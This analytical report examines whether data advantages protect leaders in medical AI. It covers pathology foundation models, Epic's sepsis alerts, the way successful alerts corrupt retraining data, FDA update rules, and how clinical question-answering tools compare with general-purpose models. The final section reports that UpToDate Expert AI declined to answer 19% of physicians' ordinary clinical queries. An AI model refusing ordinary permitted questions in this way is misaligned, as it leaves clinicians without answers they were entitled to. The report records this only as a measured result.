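In *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data*, Karasikov, van Doorn and colleagues (2025) asked whether a leading model needs so many slides. Their first model, Midnight-12k, released in April 2025, was trained only on TCGA. Their second, Midnight-92k, was also trained on 80,000 private slides from the Netherlands Cancer Institute. They compared both with other developers' models on 13 scores, covering tasks such as classifying tissue, outlining cells and predicting gene activity. The last column leaves out one task, in which the classifier had to learn from only ten tiles of each class to spot breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes.

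| Model | Slides used for pretraining | Average of all 13 scores | Score with ten labelled tiles per class | Average of the other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI-2 | 350,000 | 0.776 | 0.885 | 0.767 |
| Midnight-92k | 92,000 | 0.767 | 0.882 | 0.758 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.766 | 0.835 | 0.760 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.763 | 0.803 | 0.760 |
| H-optimus-0 | 500,000 | 0.755 | 0.831 | 0.749 |
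| UNI | 100,000 | 0.749 | 0.833 | 0.742 |
| Model trained only on natural images | None | 0.674 | 0.721 | 0.670 |

Virchow2 was trained on 258 times as many slides as Midnight-12k, and its average score was 0.003 higher. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty of 0.004 to 0.006 that Karasikov and colleagues report for these averages. Without the ten-tile task, the two models are level.

A small collection of slides can supply many training images. Karasikov and colleagues cut tiles from random positions and at four magnifications throughout training, using 384 million tiles, or about 32,000 per slide. They started from network weights that Meta had trained on natural images, and varied the stain colours so that the model would depend less on any one laboratory's dyes. They also filtered out tiles with little useful tissue, such as those showing mostly fat, and replaced the regulariser,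 the part of the training objective that keeps embeddings from bunching together, with a more stable one.

To find out which changes mattered, the team trained smaller networks on TCGA. Training failed with neither the filter nor the new regulariser. With the filter alone, the average on one set of tests was 0.704, and with all the changes it was 0.753. Nearly all of that gain came from the regulariser, since the colour changes barely affected these tests. Adding the 80,000 private slides raised the average only to 0.759. The team had taken both the filter and the regulariser from the published description of Virchow2, so the leader's research helped a rival come close to its performance with far less data.

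### OpenMidnight at a cost of $800

Karasikov and colleagues trained Midnight on 32 high-end processors for two weeks and released its weights but not its training code. In *OpenMidnight*, Grandhi, Chihoub and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model with open code. Training their version 1.1, published in November 2026, took about 320 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), a 34th of Midnight's total, and cost an estimated $800. They tested it against 13 other models, three of them trained only on natural images, and ranked all 14 on five measures. The table gives the sum of each model's ranks, where lower is better, and its score when the classifier had only 16 labelled examples of each class.

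| Model | Slides | Source | Sum of ranks | Score with 16 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI-2 | 350,000 | Private | 11 | 79.8 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 177,000 | Public | 18 | 79.4 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | Private | 24 | 74.0 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 12,000 | Public | 25 | 74.0 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | Public | 26 | 71.5 |
| H-optimus-0 | Over 500,000 | Private | 28 | 76.2 |

OpenMidnight 1.1 ranked fourth and was the best of all the models at outlining tissue and cells. Its confidence scores were the least reliable of any pathology model in the comparison, which could matter to a doctor deciding whether to trust a result.

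Grandhi and colleagues also trained an earlier version on a random quarter of its slides, about 3,000. The average over ten tests fell only from 0.815 to 0.807. Almost all of the drop came from one test on breast tissue, and the average of the other nine stayed at 0.80. The team trained each version once, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

But there is a lower limit. When Karasikov and colleagues trained their large network on about 1,000 slides, the results were far worse. The two teams used different methods, but their results together suggest that a developer needs between 1,000 and 3,000 varied slides before the benefit starts to level off. This resembles the S-shaped learning curve in Hagiu and Wright's model, and the minimum is low enough for a newcomer to reach with public data. The Netherlands Cancer Institute alone supplied 80,000 slides from about 10,000 patients.

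### What private slides may still buy

UNI-2, which was trained on private slides, came first among the original models in both comparisons. It was released in January 2025 and was still ahead of the public-data models in November 2026, almost two years later. Virchow2 was trained on about nine times as many slides but ranks lower, so the number of slides alone can't explain UNI-2's lead. The choice of slides or the training method may matter more.

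UNI-2's advantage is clearest when labelled examples are scarce. With 16 per class, it scored 5.8 points higher than OpenMidnight 1.1. The two Midnight models show a similar pattern. Adding 80,000 private slides raised the ten-tile score from 0.803 to 0.882, while the average of the other scores fell slightly, from 0.760 to 0.758. A private archive could therefore be most useful to a company developing a test for a rare tumour, which would have few labelled cases.

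Public data and better training can also improve few-label results. GenBio-PathFM almost matched UNI-2 with 177,000 slides, all from public sources. OpenMidnight's few-label score rose from 43.6 in its first version to 74.0 in version 1.1 without any new slides. Version 1.1 corrected several settings, including a regulariser with the wrong sign, which had pushed embeddings together instead of spreading them out. With plenty of labels, the two versions scored 84.8 and 85.2, so a company that looked only at well-labelled tests would have missed the problem.

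Many of the tests may also be too easy, or their labels too inconsistent, to show what a larger archive adds. On one set of colorectal tissue images, every pathology model in the Midnight comparison scored between 0.954 and 0.970, and the model trained only on natural images scored 0.943. Prostate grading is much harder, but the pathology models still scored within a narrow range, from 0.643 to 0.675. Pathologists often disagree about grades, so part of the remaining error may come from the labels. More slides cannot reduce that part, which belongs to the floor in a scaling law.

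The small models started with weights trained on natural images. Before seeing any slides, OpenMidnight's network scored 0.74 with these weights and 0.37 with random ones. After training on TCGA, the scores were 0.80 and 0.78, so the natural-image weights added only 0.02 to the final score. Owners of large archives can download the same weights, but a newcomer gains more from them because it has fewer slides to learn from.

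In their preprint, Karasikov and colleagues argue that today's algorithms have unused potential that developers could exploit "at truly large scale," and they do not conclude that small collections are always enough. The conference version omits this passage and declares no competing interests, although most of the team work at kaiko.ai, a company that builds pathology models. Several of OpenMidnight's developers work at another company, the medical AI firm Sophont. Both teams have an interest in showing that good methods can replace a huge archive, but outsiders can download their models and check the scores.

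Choosing slides carefully may be another substitute for volume. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review, cites a study in which a model trained on a curated collection with a tenth as many slides matched Virchow. Public collections have also grown. *DaX* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Alibaba researchers, used 104,569 public slides, slightly more than UNI had used two years earlier.

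### Copying a model without its slides

A rival can also benefit from a private archive indirectly, by distilling a model trained on it. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. In *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology*, Filiot, Dop and colleagues (2025) distilled H-optimus-0, a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on more than 500,000 private slides. The student, H0-mini, has 86 million parameters and was trained on only 6,093 TCGA slides.

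Phikon is a useful comparison for H0-mini because it is the same size and learned from the same slides, but without a teacher. On a set of seven tests, H-optimus-0 averaged 0.789, H0-mini 0.782 and Phikon 0.767. At predicting gene activity, they scored 0.422, 0.404 and 0.378. H0-mini thus closed about two-thirds of the gap between Phikon and H-optimus-0 on the seven tests and three-fifths on gene activity, though some of that gain may come from newer training methods rather than distillation. H0-mini also gave more consistent results than H-optimus-0 when laboratories scanned the same tissue on different machines.

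The researchers who made this copy worked at Owkin and at Bioptimus, which had built H-optimus-0, so they had the owner's help. Their method needed the teacher's final layer as well as its embeddings, and they had not tested whether it works without that layer. A developer can therefore make distillation harder by withholding part of the model or forbidding copies in the licence.

Keeping the whole model secret gives more protection but also prevents independent tests. Karasikov and colleagues could not evaluate Atlas, a model from Mayo Clinic, the Charité hospital in Berlin and the company Aignostics, because its weights were not public. If a secret model has a large lead, these comparisons would not show it.

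### Slide counts in independent clinical tests

Developers choose the tests for their own models, so independent comparisons on patients from other hospitals are stronger evidence. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 31 tasks, using slides from 6,818 patients with lung, colorectal, stomach or breast cancer. The researchers trained every classifier on TCGA and tested it on patients whose slides none of the foundation models had been trained on. One of the institutions behind the study is a company, StratifAI.

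CONCH and Virchow2 had the highest average AUC, both 0.71. CONCH was trained on 1.17 million image-caption pairs and beat BiomedCLIP, which was trained on 15 million. Among the models trained on images alone, those with more slides tended to do better, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak evidence against an effect, because with only 12 such models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant. The study could easily miss a moderate benefit from more slides.

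Variety had a clearer effect. Performance on tasks about the tissue's appearance correlated significantly with the number of tissue types in the training slides and with the number of patients. Virchow2's slides cover about 200 tissue types, compared with 20 to 30 for the other models. A large cancer centre collects such variety in its normal work, so a private archive may be valuable for its range even when its size adds little.

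Nineteen of the tasks involved biomarkers, molecular features such as gene mutations that can guide treatment. For biomarkers and other features found in 7% to 15% of the training patients, Prov-GigaPath led with an AUC of 0.74, followed by Virchow at 0.73 and CONCH at 0.72. The top two models were both trained on private slides, but Prov-GigaPath used 171,000 and Virchow used 1.5 million.

Gevaert, Bareja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Vision and Pathology Foundation Models for Computational Pathology*, found a clearer threshold across 31 models and 41 tasks. Models trained on fewer than 100,000 slides did significantly worse than those trained on more, but models trained on over a million did not do significantly better than those trained on 100,000 to a million. Virchow2 ranked first overall. Many of the models trained on few slides were also older, so outdated methods probably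 explain part of their disadvantage. Midnight's results suggest that better training can lower the threshold.

Ammeling and colleagues summarise other benchmarks with similar results. Campanella and colleagues (2025) tested models on routine slides from three health systems and found that they mostly performed alike, though H-optimus-0 and Prov-GigaPath were significantly better on a few tasks. Ma and colleagues (2025) compared 19 models on slides from ten hospitals, and Virchow2 and H-optimus-1 did best. Models trained on large archives are near the top of most rankings, but the one trained on the largest archive does not always come first.

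The effect of training on more slides is harder to judge for rare cancers. Most of the evidence comes from the models' developers, including Virchow's original paper, *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection*. *A Clinical-grade Universal Foundation Model for Intraoperative Pathology* (2025) reports an AUC above 0.95 for its own model, CRISP, on rare tumours from parts of the body that were new to the model. *Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping* (2025) covers rare cancers in adults and children, but it compares ways of adapting models to a few labelled examples rather than archives of different sizes.

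### Different scanners and laboratories

A model may also fail because a new hospital's slides look different. Laboratories use different stains and scanners, and embeddings record these differences along with the biology. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that most of the ten models tested grouped images by hospital more clearly than by type of tissue. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a simple classifier correctly identified a tile's prostate slide from its embedding 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Accuracy was 20 to 27 percentage points lower on new slides than on slides the classifier had learned from.

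PathoROB, a benchmark with images from 34 medical centres, gives each model an index of how far biology outweighs the hospital in determining which images have similar embeddings. A higher index is better. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, who work mainly at the company Waiv, measured this index for ten models before and after extra training designed to make them ignore differences in stains and scanners. The results for six of the models are below.

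| Model | Slides used for pretraining | Robustness index | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 177,000 public | 0.886 | 0.918 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million private | 0.858 | 0.918 |
| H-optimus-0 | Over 500,000 private | 0.811 | 0.917 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 public | 0.759 | 0.924 |
| UNI-2 | 350,000 private | 0.757 | 0.908 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 private | 0.622 | 0.885 |

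Slide count was a poor guide to robustness even before fine-tuning. Midnight-12k and UNI-2 were equally robust, although UNI-2 was trained on about 29 times as many slides. After fine-tuning, Midnight-12k was the most robust model, and on three benchmarks of general performance it ranked above every model that had not been fine-tuned. But fine-tuning also improved UNI-2, which still came first on those benchmarks. A method that anyone can use may improve all the models without changing which one leads.

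Two other papers also give evidence that more training data does not solve the problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an experiment that scanned identical slides on different machines. Neither model size nor the scale of pretraining reliably predicted robustness. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) tested whether models recognise similar tissue in images from different sources. Pathology models trained on more than 100 million tiles did about as well as those trained on far fewer, and even the cheapest general-purpose language models that accept images did better than all of them.

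A few labelled slides from the new hospital can help more than a larger archive from elsewhere. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) found that adding a small share of labelled data from the second of two sites quickly improved grading there. In Ammeling and colleagues' tests on dividing cells, training a small set of parameters added to the model brought it close to full performance with 10% of the labelled data. A newcomer can get such slides from the hospital that buys its product, if the pathologists there have time to label them.

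## Sepsis alerts and whether use improves a model

The ECG and pathology models learned from archives that hospitals had built before the models existed. In a data flywheel, by contrast, using the product has to produce data that improves it. Hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, are a good test of whether this happens. Hundreds of US hospitals have used them for years, and a patient's record usually shows within days what happened after each warning.

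### Epic's first model and the test at Michigan

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression, a formula that gives each piece of patient information a fixed weight and combines them into a risk score. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

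In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the university. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Patient Safety Solutions gives a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, or 70 in every 1,000. At those rates, the model would flag about 23 of the 70, miss the other 47, and raise about 158 false alarms.

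Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the problem to the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. It also used antibiotic orders as an input. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for the model's poor performance. The Michigan team ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted, since those were too late to help.

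More billing codes could not have fixed this, because they would have made Epic's estimates more precise without changing the fact that it was estimating the wrong thing.

### A second version trained at each hospital

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaced the single formula with a large set of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both a suspected infection and failing organs. Each hospital could now train the model on its own patients.

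Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had first tuned it to its own records. The table shows how it performed at the setting that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers the alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
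| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version beat it at every site. But results still varied a great deal between sites. A score of 20 would set off the alert at Michigan but at none of the other sites. The model did better where more patients already had sepsis on arrival, and worse at the two large referral centres, whose patients were more complex.

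These figures also leave out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has not yet had a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour, before the model had produced a usable score.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Boston. The AUC was 0.89 by the Sepsis-3 definition. It fell to 0.75 when the team counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, which doctors commonly do when they suspect sepsis. Some of that fall may come from a change in which patients remained in the analysis, because precision rose at the same time. But the result suggests that the model still gets some of its accuracy from doctors' suspicions.

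Nurses and doctors may also find the alerts less reliable than the AUC implies. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies evaluate such a model once per patient rather than once per prediction. Wong and colleagues did both. In their per-prediction evaluation, a prediction above the alert threshold counted as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours. At Michigan, switching from per-patient to per-prediction evaluation lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.75 and the share of correct warnings from 13% to 2%.

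### What hundreds of hospitals taught Epic

The second version is clearly better, but little in its published history depended on the first being widely used. The first version had fixed weights, so it did not learn from the patients it scored. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic developed the second version on data from three health systems, and a start-up could hope to sign up that many.

Wide installation did help indirectly. A model in hundreds of hospitals attracts independent testers, and Epic then corrected the faults they criticized. But the testers published their criticisms in medical journals, where Epic's competitors could read them too.

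The local training is within-user learning. Mass General Brigham matched the model's inputs to its own records and trained it on about 250,000 encounters, which may make its hospitals less willing to leave Epic. This training doesn't help a new customer elsewhere unless Epic uses what it learns there to improve the starting version. It is also unclear how much the local training adds, because Wong and colleagues had no version without it to compare.

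Organisations were slow to adopt the more accurate second version. In May 2025, two and a half years after its release, 78 organisations ran it and 125 still ran the first. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals ran the second version, while more than 100 organisations still ran the first. The work of training the model locally may explain some of the delay.

Developers with far fewer installations than Epic have reported better results. Wong and colleagues note that Epic's second version generally has a lower AUC than the AUCs published for three other systems, COMPOSER, Sepsis Watch and the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. Those figures come from different patients, so the comparison is only rough.

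In April 2026 the FDA cleared a sepsis alert made by Bayesian Health, a New York company. The alert works with any vendor's record system. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026), a copy of the FDA summary, describes a test on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. The alert flagged 79% of patients with sepsis and about 10% of those without it. At one of the settings tested in Boston, the second version of Epic's alert flagged 82% of patients with sepsis and 19% of those without it. The two studies identified sepsis in different ways, and Bayesian Health supplied its own results, but these figures don't suggest that Epic's hundreds of hospitals gave it a more accurate alert.

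### How a useful alert spoils its own training data

If Epic collected the outcome of every alert and retrained its model on them, the model could get worse, because a successful warning changes the outcome it predicted. The warned patient receives treatment and recovers, so the record shows dangerous signs followed by a good result.

In a hypothetical group of hospitals, 1,000 patients a year arrive with the same signs, such as a racing pulse and falling blood pressure. Without an alert, 200 of them develop organ failure, so a model trained on their records predicts a 20% risk for such patients. The hospitals set the alert to fire at a predicted risk of 10% or more. Doctors then treat all 1,000 patients early and prevent three-quarters of the organ failures. The vendor retrains the model each year on the latest records.

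| Year | Alert for these signs | Organ failures | Risk the model learns from that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not yet installed | 200 | 20% |
| 2 | Fires | 50 | 5% |
| 3 | Silent after retraining | 200 | 20% |
| 4 | Fires again | 50 | 5% |

In year 3, 150 patients suffer organ failure that the old model would have helped to prevent. Training on all past years together only delays the mistake. The learned risk would be 12.5% after year 2, 10% after year 3 and 8.75% after year 4, when the alert would stop firing. This happens faster the better the alert works. If early treatment prevented nothing, the recorded risk would stay at the true 20%.

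An alert can also distort the records in the opposite direction. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors order both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts them to order both, a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason can be recorded as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They consider a large effect unlikely, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version and recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new one arrived. Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians during its test.

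### A simulation of repeated retraining

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues measured how much damage retraining might do, using records of 130,000 intensive care patients from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The final version appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023.

In one experiment, researchers divided the Boston records into ten successive periods and trained a model on the first to predict death. They then simulated its use in the next period. For a chosen share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, they changed the recorded outcome to survival, as if the warning had saved them. They retrained the model with these changes and repeated the process for each later period.

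Even when the warnings saved only 5% of correctly flagged patients, one round of retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the alert set to catch 90% of deaths both before and after retraining, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, which would raise false alarms from about 560 to 730 per 1,000 patients who would survive anyway. The losses levelled off after two or three rounds. Across the published analyses of this kind, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

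Successful treatment caused only part of this loss. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect some patients whom the model rated as safe, so it changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients correctly rated as safe. In a group where few patients die, these added deaths can be about as numerous as the lives saved. The share of warnings that save a patient was also assumed, and nobody knows what it is for sepsis alerts in practice.

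In a second experiment, hospitals used a model that warned of kidney injury, and the team later trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed soon after a kidney injury. When the warnings prevented the injury in half of the correctly flagged patients, the records changed to show that 185 of those who had died survived. The new model had a specificity of 0.54, compared with 0.63 for one trained on unaltered records.

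One company's alert can spoil the data for every other company's model, including general models of the whole record such as Epic's Curiosity. Records from before a hospital installed its alerts may therefore become more valuable. A vendor that already has them gains an advantage, although hospitals keep them too and can license them to a rival.

Software that detects a condition the patient already has largely avoids this problem, because treatment cannot undo a past diagnosis. If an ECG model finds an irregular rhythm and the doctor treats it, the original recording still shows it. A flywheel is therefore more likely to work for diagnosis than for prediction.

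Leaving the model unchanged is also unsafe. Vaid and colleagues cite a hospital that switched off its sepsis model after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients. Vendors eventually have to update their models, so they need a way to correct the records.

### Ways to recover the true risk

The simplest correction is to drop every patient whom doctors treated because of an alert. Vaid and colleagues tried this, and also tried keeping those patients but adding a marker that someone had acted on a prediction. In the retraining experiment, both methods mostly restored precision but not specificity. In the experiment with two models, they helped somewhat when the first model had changed few outcomes and made no noticeable difference when it had changed many. The model also tended to rely too heavily on the marker and then did worse on later patients.

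Dropping treated patients biases the model because doctors do not choose whom to treat at random. Suppose doctors now treat only the sicker half of the same 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 160 of those 500 would have organ failure, and treatment reduces the number to 40. Of the 500 untreated patients, 40 also have organ failure. A model trained only on untreated patients learns a risk of 8%, but the whole group's risk without treatment is 20%. Because 8% of the treated patients also have organ failure, the treatment appears to have no effect, although it prevents 120 cases.

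A hospital can avoid this bias by choosing a small share of patients at random and not showing their doctors the alert. If it holds out 100 of the 1,000 patients, about 20 will have organ failure, and the model can learn the true risk from the held-out group. However, the alert would have prevented organ failure in 15 of those 20, which an ethics committee may find hard to accept once there is good evidence that the alert works. With only 100 patients, the estimate is also imprecise and could easily fall anywhere from 12% to 28%.

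A vendor with many hospitals would have an advantage here. If 100 hospitals each saw 1,000 such patients a year and withheld the alert from 1% of them, the vendor would get 1,000 cases a year that the alert had not affected, while each hospital would withhold it from only ten patients. Another option is to run a new model silently before launch, as Mass General Brigham did. No patient loses a warning that doctors already had, but the supply of unaffected cases ends when the alert goes live.

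**Recording treatment** means logging who saw each alert, when they saw it and what they did next. Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to start immediately, because nobody can reconstruct this information afterwards. Without a log, data from every patient who received a positive prediction may be unsuitable for later training. The company that supplies the record system is well placed to keep one, because the alert and the doctor's orders both pass through its software. An outside company has to ask the hospital for the orders.

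**Causal methods** use the log to estimate what would have happened to treated patients without treatment. In the example, an analyst would compare treated and untreated patients who were equally ill, and find that treatment prevented most of the organ failures. This works only if the record contains everything that influenced the doctor's choice. If a doctor treated someone because the patient looked grey and confused, and nobody wrote that down, the comparison will be wrong. The method also needs some similar patients who went untreated, and there are few of them when an alert is very successful.

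### Permission to learn from hospitals' records

A vendor needs the hospital's permission to apply any of these corrections. Running the alert and adjusting it to that hospital's patients are part of the service. Training a product for other customers is a different purpose, so vendors usually rely on de-identified records for that, if their contract lets them create any.

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, allows two ways to de-identify patient data. A vendor can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names and exact dates, or it can have an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Sepsis develops over hours, so a vendor that removes the dates has to keep the time between events, or the data will be of little use.

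The terms of the contract determine what the vendor can learn. The software calculates an alert score from a patient's pulse, blood pressure and test results, without using whether the patient later died. If the contract covers only these inputs, the vendor doesn't get outcomes to use as labels. For the corrections above, the vendor also needs the log of alerts and treatments, and a right to keep using the data after the hospital leaves.

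Local training requires much less from a hospital because its records can stay in its own system and serve its own patients. Within-user learning is therefore legally easier than the pooled learning that a data network effect depends on. A hospital has little reason to grant broad rights to its data if a locally trained alert already meets its needs.

### FDA rules on updating a model

Medical-device rules can slow the data flywheel even when a vendor has good data. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the exemption for some decision-support software does not cover critical, time-sensitive decisions, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. The CITI Program, which trains research staff, lists sepsis alerts among the FDA's examples of software that remains a medical device. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows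 how the FDA interprets the law.

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker update a cleared device within agreed bounds. It lists the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses the likely benefits and risks. The FDA first proposed these plans in 2019, and the current guidance dates from August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the guidance, stress that the maker avoids a new filing only if it follows the plan exactly.

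The agreed plan for Fibresolve, the lung-scarring test, required the maker to keep every patient used for retraining out of the final test, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The maker also had to show that the new version met the original accuracy targets and was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

The FDA authorised the first plan for an AI device in the third quarter of 2023, and only about 5% of the AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Eglovitch reports that makers with different amounts of experience obtained plans, so the researchers who counted the plans could not say what was stopping other makers. Public records for 28% of the plans lacked at least one element the FDA recommends, which makes it harder for a hospital to find out how its software may change.

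Bayesian Health's sepsis alert has no such plan. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows that the agency received the application in March 2025 and cleared the device almost 14 months later. The company may be able to make minor changes without filing again, but a substantially retrained model would probably need another review.

A change control plan speeds up updates but does not make the training data more reliable. Suppose a maker retrains its alert on records from hospitals that use it, then tests the new version on other patients from the same hospitals. The warnings have changed the outcomes in both sets of records. A model that has learned to treat falling blood pressure as harmless would match the test data and could pass, even if the maker followed the plan exactly. To catch the error, the maker would have to test the model on patients whose doctors had not seen the alert.

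## Question-answering tools for doctors against general-purpose models

Unlike sepsis alerts, tools that answer doctors' questions mostly leave no record of what happened to each patient. If a doctor asks which antibiotic suits a pregnant patient, the company behind the tool gets the question but rarely finds out how the patient fared. Hundreds of thousands of US doctors now use such tools, which compete with general-purpose large language models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude.

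These tools depend much more on medical literature and records of their own use than on patient records. Publishers can license the same literature to several companies, so a leader's main exclusive data is its users' questions. The case is therefore useful for judging whether usage data protects a leader, but it provides little evidence about companies with exclusive scans or patient outcome data.

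### How the tools find an answer

OpenEvidence, founded in 2021, is a search engine and chatbot for clinicians. It grew by giving doctors free access and selling advertisements, according to Palmer's *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (2026). UpToDate Expert AI comes from Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate, a reference work that doctors had long used to look up treatments.

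Both tools rely heavily on retrieval-augmented generation. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* explains that the software retrieves relevant information from a collection of documents, which a language model then uses to write a response. If a doctor asks how soon after giving birth a woman with prediabetes should have her blood sugar checked, the software searches guidelines, journal articles and expert summaries, and passes the best matches to the language model along with the question. The model writes an answer that cites them. When a guideline changes, the company can replace the document without retraining the model.

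Answers take longer when a tool does more searching. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, OpenEvidence offered doctors three models from September 2026. The fastest responds in under five seconds, another takes about 30 seconds, and the slowest spends about five minutes on a full report. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, point out that searching can also make answers worse if the software picks the wrong passages or the model uses them badly.

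OpenEvidence pays for access to some of what it searches. It made agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* in 2025, according to Contrary Research. Its sources also include OncoKB, a database of which tumour mutations should affect treatment, and the guidelines of the main US cancer network, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*.

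### What doctors' questions can teach

OpenEvidence grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Over that period, clinicians asked it 270 million questions. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article about the same study on a French-language medical AI site, reports that about 90% of users return from one month to the next and that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

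These questions show OpenEvidence what doctors want to know and how they phrase it. About a third concern treatment, and 13.9% concern diagnosis. The company could use the questions to decide which journals to license, which kinds of answer to improve, and what to include in its own tests. Follow-up questions and clicks on citations might also show which answers left doctors unsatisfied.

But questions don't come with the right answers, so if a doctor asks for a dose and closes the page, the company can't tell from that whether the dose it gave was correct. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fall outside the doctor's own field, where the doctor is less likely to notice a mistake. The most useful feedback may come from new users. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's founder and chief executive, told Palmer that doctors tend to start with questions they already know the answer to,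 and use the responses to decide how far to trust the tool.

OpenEvidence keeps its training methods and underlying models secret, so outsiders can't tell how much it has learned from its users. They can only test whether OpenEvidence, with all the questions its users have asked, gives better answers than its rivals.

### The comparison in *Nature Medicine*

In June 2026, Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues, mostly at NYU Langone Health, published a three-stage test in *Nature Medicine*. It compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general-purpose models.

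The first stage used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a public collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second used 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, in which graders check each answer against a list of criteria. The last used 100 real queries that clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, with three of them scoring each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The scores below come from Dennstädt, in *Medicine*.

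| System | Exam questions correct | HealthBench score (out of 100) | Physicians' rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google's AI search summary | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |

The general-purpose models did better than the clinical tools in every stage, but by very different margins. On the exam, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500. In the last stage, all 12 physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools, and the summary Google shows above its search results did about as well as the clinical tools. The *Peer Review File*, which the journal released with the study, shows that OpenEvidence's lowest mark was for clarity, at 2.84, and that UpToDate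 declined to answer 19% of the queries. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful or invented information.

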